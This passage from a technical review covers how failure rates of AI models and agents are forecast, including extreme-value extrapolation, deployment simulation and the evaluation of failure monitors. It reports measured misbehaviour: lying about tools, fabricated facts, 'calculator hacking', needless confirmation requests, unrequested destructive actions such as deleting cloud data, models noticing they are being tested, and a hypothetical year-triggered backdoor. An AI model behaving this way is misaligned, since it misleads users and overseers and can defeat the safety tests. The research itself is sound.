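1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, record the share of test queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
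4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. To forecast for n queries, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, then convert it back to a probability:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

About one query in n should have a probability of p(n) or more.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the log of the share falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. They chose it partly by analogy with how regularly language models' errors shrink with more training. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

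On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. In the invented example below, the developer has measured the first two rows. The exponent goes from −4 to −3 between them, so the factor is 3/4. The other rows are forecasts that use this factor.

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ (0.01%) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ (0.1%) |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·²⁵ (0.56%) |
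| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁶⁹ (2.1%) |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹·²⁷ (5.4%) |

A deployment can be risky even if each query is unlikely to cause a failure. If each query i gets one response, which fails with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). For 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, this is about 63%.

### Range and errors of the forecasts

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test and forecast the results for larger sets.

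They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
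| Share of queries above a given probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any failure in 10,000 to 500,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel method clearly beats the baseline, but its error of 1.7 still means being off by a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny because each was for one exact sentence, so a large factor could still be a small absolute difference. The Gumbel method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This matters because an underestimate can make a dangerous system look safe.

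The errors were much smaller in a more realistic test, where the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 when assuming that the highest probability observed in testing would not change. However, these forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries.

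In another experiment, researchers varied the instructions that tell a model what kind of assistant to be, then asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as resisting a shutdown. The Gumbel method again predicted more accurately than the baseline on individual questions, but the two methods had similar errors when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions. The experiment also tested only multiple-choice answers, which are very different from actions taken with tools.

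The longest forecast by Jones and colleagues went from 1,000 test queries to 500,000, and they had to reuse queries for sets above 100,000. They expect the method to extend easily to billions of queries. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 to a billion is more than twice as far on a logarithmic scale as going from 1,000 to 500,000. In one of their applications, the forecasts were somewhat too high, and the overestimate grew as they extrapolated further.

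### When real use differs from the test

The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, and its estimate can be far off if they don't. Suppose 1% of queries are risky and cause a failure one time in 1,000, and the rest never do. On average, the model will fail 10 times in a million queries. If risky queries grow to 5% of the total, it will fail 50 times. If a new tool also makes failure five times as likely on those queries, it will fail 250 times.

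Replacing the model also changes the probabilities, just as it makes old benchmark success rates out of date. People who want to cause a failure may also adapt. Someone who finds a query that causes one can repeat or share it, so the queries are no longer independent draws from a fixed distribution.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the extreme example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests that contain no sign of that year could give every query a failure probability near zero, and extrapolating from those probabilities would not reveal the problem.

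### OpenAI's estimates and later rates

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's pre-release estimates of a new model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. The researchers made the estimates by simulating deployment rather than extrapolating. They took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next response. A second language model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, it checked the new model's real conversations in the same way.

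The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Old rate (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate after release |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
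| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low, the largest error for GPT-5.4.

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted rates and the rates measured later had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, so forecasts can get a high correlation just by ranking common kinds above rare ones. Similarly, a monitor can get a high pooled AUROC by recognising hard tasks.

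Assuming that nothing will change is a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was not significantly better than repeating GPT-5.2's rates (p = 0.66). In the published figures, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the later rate, as were 13 of the 20 old rates. Copying old labels was a similarly strong baseline in defect prediction.

The simulation was more useful for predicting changes. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. On the 13 large changes that could be compared, the simulation predicted 12 directions correctly, compared with 7 for those tests. A developer could have learned in advance that the rate of lying about tools would roughly triple, which the old rate could not have shown.

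OpenAI improved its simulation after releasing GPT-5.4, then finalised the forecasts in the table before the researchers looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts, from before release, did not significantly beat the old rates either. The forecast and observed rates can also match and both be wrong if the checking model fails to label some kind of misbehaviour both before and after release.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in its own conversations. This kept the users the same, but the largest errors remained. Differences between the simulation and the real product, including its tools, caused most of the error. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly blame a software mismatch that they have since fixed.

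Estimates were less accurate when the change in users was larger. Those based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

OpenAI later made similar forecasts for GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.4 conversations, and warned that users' conversations and its own data processing change over time. In the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI says it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much. Such a forecast can be tested only if the developer keeps the measurement the same until after release.

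Simulation also tends to miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. The extreme-value method is meant for such cases, but no published study appears to have compared its forecasts with failure rates after a real release.

Another approach is to make failures more common in the test and correct for it afterwards. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by sampling from an altered, less safe version of the model. The method weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a harmful response, each instance counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities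 of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no failures. However, the method estimates the risk of a particular query and doesn't show which queries users will send.

### Forecasts for agents

No published study appears to compare an agent's forecast failure rate with the rate observed after its public release. Agents are harder to simulate than chat models because they act on files and services outside the conversation. Rerunning old tasks on live systems with an unreleased agent could cause the damage that the developer wants to predict.

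Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI employees. This model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge asked to pick the real run from a real and simulated pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model had none of these resources, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, the rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones. They published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but no later rates to compare them with.

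The GPT-5.6 Sol system card comes closest to checking a simulation's predictions against actual use. The simulation predicted an increase in actions that users would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI reports increases "of similar magnitude" when its employees used the model, but gives no error figure. Some of the simulated tasks also came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction was not based only on the previous model's use.

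OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast based on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Because there are so few flags, Astra's 34 is consistent with an expected number anywhere from about 24 to 47. The card does not include a rate measured after release.

Astra's written reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs. The rate was 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast will be too low. Among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is some reassurance, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

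## Which problems recur and which fixes carry over

Research on agent failure has repeated most of the problems of defect prediction, though several have changed form. In the table, "variant" means that a problem has a similar effect but a new cause.

| Problem | Defect prediction | Agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor transfer | 21 of 622 cross-project trials succeeded | Predicted and actual difficulty had a correlation of 0.40 on familiar benchmarks and 0.23 on unseen ones | Same |
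| Change over time | One method's F1 was above 0.8 at one date and about 0.35 six months later | No published study appears to predict which tasks a later agent will fail | No test yet |
| Leakage | Copied records, training on later releases | Reference solutions, checkpoints that depend on a run's final length, solutions the model has memorised | Variant |
| Inflated scores | Ranking modules by size matched most cross-project methods | A task's past failure rate gives a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but a within-task AUROC of 0.5 | Variant |
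| Faulty labels | Only 24% of Devign's "vulnerable" labels were correct | 59% of the often-failed tasks that OpenAI audited had serious faults | Variant |
| Little practical benefit | Google's warnings had no measurable effect on reviewers | A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 changed success rates by −30 to +2.8 points | Same |

Among the variants, inflated scores are the closest parallel between the two fields. Much of a predictor's score comes from one simple property, which is code size in defect prediction and task difficulty in agent failure prediction.

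A broken test affects every agent's results, but it is easier to repair than a set of wrong defect labels. Someone who corrects the test can rerun it on the agents' saved code and fix all the results at once.

In the last row, "same" means that in both fields a predictor's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness, not that predictions never help.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent failed by chance or because the task is hard, but few data sets include many repeats. Krsteski and Meyer collected 415,470 results, but these average only 1.2 attempts per agent and task, so a failure in their data could have either cause.

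A handful of repeats may not be enough either. If an agent solves a task with probability q, the chance that r runs include both a success and a failure is

1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ.

If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 34% in four runs and 65% in ten, so after four runs the task will usually look like one the agent always solves.

Local training data are also much cheaper for agents than for software modules. Turhan and colleagues estimated that a team needs two to four person-months to write and test 100 modules. At Ge and colleagues' price for SWE-bench Verified, 100 agent runs cost $70 to $100, although a company must also prepare the tasks and a way to check the results.

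A company that needs only an agent's overall success rate can estimate it with few runs. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) used one agent's past results to select tasks for testing others. For one other family of agents, estimates from 10 tasks (about 2% of the benchmark) were off by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The average error fell to 4.0 points with 50 tasks and 2.8 with 100.

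Two software projects seldom share a whole development team, but many companies use the same model. Records of a model's failures at one company might therefore help predict its failures at another, even if the companies' code has little in common. No published study appears to have tested a failure predictor across two companies' deployments.

These advantages last only while the agent uses the same model. A project's defect data become less useful gradually as developers come and go. Switching models is more like replacing the whole team at once, so records of the old model's failures may be of little use in predicting the new one's.

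AI agents may have memorised the solutions to their tasks, a problem with no counterpart in defect prediction research. In that research, leakage gives the predictor information it shouldn't have. If an agent's model saw a task's solution in training, the leakage affects the agent's own results, so no way of splitting the data on its failures can remove it. The only safe test uses tasks that the model can't have seen, such as recent or private ones.

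### Splitting and filtering the data

Testing on whole projects held out of training carries over to agents, but what to hold out depends on how people will use the predictor. A company that will use the predictor on its own repositories can train on their old runs and test on newer ones. It should hold out all runs from some repositories if it will use the predictor on a new customer's code, and all runs from some models if it plans to change models.

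How well a signal predicts can depend on the data used to test it. In Dao and colleagues' study, the size of a change predicted review effort well for later pull requests but poorly in new repositories. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study of 9,374 coding runs in which failed runs were longer than successful runs by the same agent, but the relation often reversed across different agents on the same task.

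Time-ordered splits need changing. Sorting runs by date keeps later results out of the predictor's training data, but if the same model produced all the runs, it doesn't test how well the predictor handles new models. For that, a researcher has to train the predictor on runs from older models and test it on runs from newer ones. A waiting period for labels is unnecessary when automated tests grade each run immediately, but it still makes sense if success means that maintainers merged a change and nobody had to undo it.

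Record filtering carries over only in part. It is worth removing copied tasks and tasks with broken tests. But researchers should keep all repeated runs of a task, because no other data can show whether a monitor detects bad runs. Those runs should all go on the same side of the training-test split. Turhan's filter, which keeps the training examples most similar to the new project, appears to be untested on agents.

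*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) provides some evidence on which leaks to look for first. The benchmark has three types of classifier and eight data sets, none of them about software. Sharma paired each leaky test with a clean one on the same split, for 600 comparisons in total.

| Leak | Average rise in AUROC (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replacing categories with average outcomes that include test records | 2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
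| Choosing inputs using all the labels | 1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Adding copies of 20% of the test records to the training data | 1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Rescaling inputs using all the records | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Filling gaps with medians of all the records | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

The first leak can occur in target encoding, which replaces a category, such as a repository's name, with its average outcome. If the average includes the test records, each test record's label affects its input. The effect is largest in small categories. For logistic regression, the rise was 5.87 points at about two records per category and 0.61 points at about fifty.

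This mistake is easy to make with repeated runs, because each task is a small category. On tau2-bench, which has four runs per task and model, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each run by the failure rate on its task. The median AUROC across 18 groups of runs was 0.954 when the rate included the run itself and 0.855 when it did not. Part of the gap arises because three runs give a rougher estimate than four. Even so, a researcher who included the run by mistake could report a score far above what the method would achieve in use.

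Choosing inputs before the split can also do more harm than Sharma's average suggests. In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) generated 200 records, each with 10,000 random inputs and a random label. They picked the 25 inputs that best matched the labels, then split the data. The classifier appeared to be 76% accurate, even though the data contained no real pattern to learn. A company that turns its agents' logs into thousands of word counts runs a similar risk if it chooses among them before the split. Yang and colleagues' automatic checker found leakage in nearly 30% of more than 100,000 public data-analysis notebooks.

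Sharma's averages are unsuitable as corrections to published scores. Four of the six public data sets were so easy that clean tests gave AUROCs above 0.98, which left little room for inflation. The benchmark also excludes leakage across time, between related records and through a model's training data, all serious risks for agents. For example, setting checkpoints at a fraction of each run's length raised the state-machine monitor's AUROC by 6.4 points, more than any average in the table.

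### Baselines and scores

Trivial baselines are the easiest fix to carry over. For agents, the most important baseline is the failure rate of other runs on the same task. If the task is new, the repository's past failure rate or the length of the run so far can replace it. When Krsteski and colleagues predicted raw difficulty across many benchmarks, their model only slightly outperformed a baseline that used each benchmark's average, though it had a clearer advantage at predicting difficulty within a benchmark. Without the baseline, they could not have told how much of the first result came from recognising the benchmark.

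A baseline also helps readers interpret F1, which ignores sound items that the predictor correctly leaves alone. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) counts all four outcomes. If TP is the number of flagged failures, FP the number of false alarms, FN the number of missed failures and TN the number of sound items left alone, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

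*Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (Yao and Shepperd, 2020) gives an example of two predictors that each find five defects, miss five and raise five false alarms, so both have an F1 of 0.5. The first correctly labels five modules as defect-free and has an MCC of 0, which is no better than chance. The second correctly labels 85 modules as defect-free and has an MCC of 0.44.

The choice between F1 and MCC can change which method looks best. *The impact of using biased performance metrics on software defect prediction research* (Yao and Shepperd, 2021) covers 38 papers that reported both scores, with 12,471 comparisons between two predictors on the same data. In 21.95% of these comparisons, the predictor with the higher F1 had the lower MCC.

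| Difference in F1 between the two predictors | Comparisons with a different winner under MCC |
|---|---:|
| Smallest third (below about 0.03) | 33% |
| Middle third | 21% |
| Largest third | 11% |

Yao and Shepperd conclude that a small difference in F1 is as likely as not to point in the wrong direction. They seem to confuse odds with probability. Switching from F1 to MCC changed the winner in 1,364 of the 4,080 closest comparisons and left it the same in 2,716, so the odds of a change are about 0.5 but the probability is one in three. Calling the direction wrong also assumes that MCC is the right score. A team that cares only about finding defects might disagree, but a conclusion about the winner is still weak if it depends this much on the choice of score.

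F1 overstates how well a predictor works, especially when agents fail often. If a share p of runs fail, flagging every run as a failure gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.10 when 5% fail and 0.91 when 83% fail. By the usual convention, flagging every run gives an MCC of 0 at either failure rate.

A predictor can still get a high MCC from task difficulty alone. In the two-task example from Django, a predictor that flags all ten runs of the harder task catches nine of the ten failures with one false alarm. Its MCC is 0.80, but it doesn't distinguish between runs of the same task. A monitor therefore also needs to be scored within each task.

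Cost-based scores carry over to agents, but the measure of cost changes. In defect prediction, cost often means the amount of code to inspect, and Esposito adjusts such scores to better account for each item's size. An agent's log records cost in tokens or dollars, so cost per solved task is easy to calculate if the monitor only stops runs. If the monitor restarts or interrupts runs, the company also has to run experiments to measure how often this helps them recover and how often it disrupts them.

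Researchers often skip even well-known precautions. *On the Use of Evaluation Measures for Defect Prediction Studies* examines 111 papers from 2010 to 2020. More than half relied on a single score or on scores prone to bias when defects are rare. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) checked a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 for nine kinds of problem. They found 427 problems, and only one paper had none.

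### Results that vary with the research group

Even a careful test may give a different result when another research group runs it. In *Researcher Bias*, Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014) combined 600 results from 42 defect-prediction studies and converted them all to MCC. They estimated that the research group accounted for 31% of the variation in scores, the data set for 11% and the type of classifier for only 1.3%, although most of the studies mainly aimed to compare classifiers.

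Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Comments on "Researcher Bias"*, objected that research groups tend to reuse the same data and measurements. Of the 23 groups, 13 had used only one family of data sets. The calculation credits the first factor with any variation it shares with later ones, so the order of the factors affects the result. Considered alone, the data set and the research group each explained 31% of the variation. For results on Eclipse data, the choice of measurements mattered more than the research group.

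Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017), in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*, pointed out that the Eclipse results were only 21% of the data and came from seven groups. They repeated the analysis on 351 results from NASA data, all with the same type of measurements. Differences between research groups accounted for 21.2% of the variation, and differences between classifiers accounted for 4.9%.

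The reply makes it unlikely that the choice of measurements explains the whole group effect. But it doesn't show that researchers favour their own methods, because groups may also differ in skill, data cleaning and choice of NASA data sets. Shepperd and colleagues accept that the group effect probably reflects several such factors. Both sides recommend testing on a wider range of data and measurements.

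For agents too, the choice of predictor may matter less than the data. In *The Intervention Paradox*, by Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), the critic that interrupted agents and sometimes spoiled their work had 0.6 billion parameters and an AUROC of 0.936. The best of the 14-billion-parameter critics the researchers also trained scored 0.927. They attribute the lack of improvement to the narrow training data, about 4,000 examples from two benchmarks.

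No one appears to have measured whether results in agent studies depend on the research group, but they could there too. The two main studies that found that monitors mostly detect task difficulty or weak models share an author, Wesley Assunção. The rebuilt state-machine monitor matched its published score on complete runs, which is some evidence that it was rebuilt correctly. Even so, a within-task test by the developers of another monitor would add more evidence than another study by the same group.

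### Local data and field trials

The fix of training predictors on local data carries over to agents. Local data are worth collecting because predictors trained elsewhere do not transfer reliably and agent runs are cheap, but a company should expect to replace much of the data with each new model.

Field trials carry over too, and are easier to run with agents than with human developers. Software can randomly assign each run to have a monitor or not, and the result may arrive within minutes. Trials are the only fix that directly measures whether acting on a prediction helps.

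### An evaluation plan for 2,000 logged runs

Suppose a company has logged 2,000 runs of one coding agent over ten weeks. Each run attempted a different task from one of 40 repositories, and 600 runs (30%) failed. The company wants a monitor that examines each run after 20 steps and restarts it from scratch if it seems likely to fail. For simplicity, assume every run lasts longer than 20 steps.

The company first writes down the tests below and the results that would end the project, so that nobody can later pick whichever score looks best. Two engineers then check a random sample of 100 outcomes without seeing any risk scores. If many labels are wrong, the company must correct them before continuing.

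The company then sorts the runs by date. It trains the monitor on the oldest 1,200, sets the alarm threshold on the next 300, and tests the monitor on the newest 500. It repeats the test on the same 500, this time scoring each run with a version of the monitor built without data from that run's repository. The first test estimates how well the monitor will work on the company's existing repositories, and the second estimates how well it will work on new ones. Neither test covers a new model, because one model produced all the runs.

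The monitor has to outperform the best of three baselines: the repository's past failure rate, the number of tokens used by step 20, and a simple predictor that reads only the task description. With 150 failures among the 500 test runs, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.05, so a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 over a baseline would be weak evidence that the monitor is better.

Suppose the monitor flags 100 of the 500 runs, and 60 of those 100 fail. Its F1 is 0.48 and its MCC is 0.33, whereas flagging every run gives an F1 of 0.46 and an MCC of 0. The monitor looks useful so far, but it may only be recognising hard tasks. We can't rule that out from these logs because each task has only one run.

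The company therefore picks 100 of the newest 500 tasks at random and runs the agent ten more times on each. At SWE-bench Verified prices, these 1,000 runs cost $700 to $1,000. Suppose 40 of the tasks have both outcomes, with three failures and seven successes each. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of a within-task AUROC when the monitor is only guessing. With F failures and S successes on each task, it is

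σ = √(Σ F × S × (F + S + 1) / 12) / Σ(F × S).

Here σ = √770 / 840 = 0.033. The test has an 80% chance of detecting a true within-task AUROC of 0.5 + 2.8σ, or about 0.59. It could miss a weaker signal, but that signal probably wouldn't justify restarts.

The company can also use the repeated runs to estimate the recovery and disruption rates before any user is affected. A restart from scratch is just another attempt at the same task, so the company can replace each flagged run with another run of that task, chosen at random. It can then count how many failures become successes and how many successes become failures.

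If the monitor passes, the live trial begins. Each run the monitor flags is randomly assigned to be restarted or left to continue. Suppose 40% of flagged runs succeed if left alone, and the company hopes restarting them will raise this to 55%. It needs about 170 flagged runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. If the monitor flags a fifth of all runs, this takes about 1,700 runs, or nine weeks at the current rate.

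Randomising only the flagged runs saves a lot of time. If a fifth of runs are flagged and their success rate rises by 15 points, the overall success rate rises by only 3 points, from 70% to 73%. Detecting that 3-point rise by switching the monitor on for half of all runs would take about 7,100 runs.

| Test | Runs | Result that would make the company abandon the monitor |
|---|---:|---|
| Newest logged runs | 500 | It does not clearly beat the best baseline |
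| Repeated runs | 1,000 | Its within-task AUROC is not reliably above 0.5, or the rehearsed restarts lose at least as many successes as they gain |
| Live trial | About 1,700 | Restarted runs do not succeed significantly more often than flagged runs left alone, or each extra solved task costs more than having an engineer do it |

A monitor that fails the second test may still help the company choose which tasks to give the agent. If the company changes the agent's model during the live trial, it should restart the trial.
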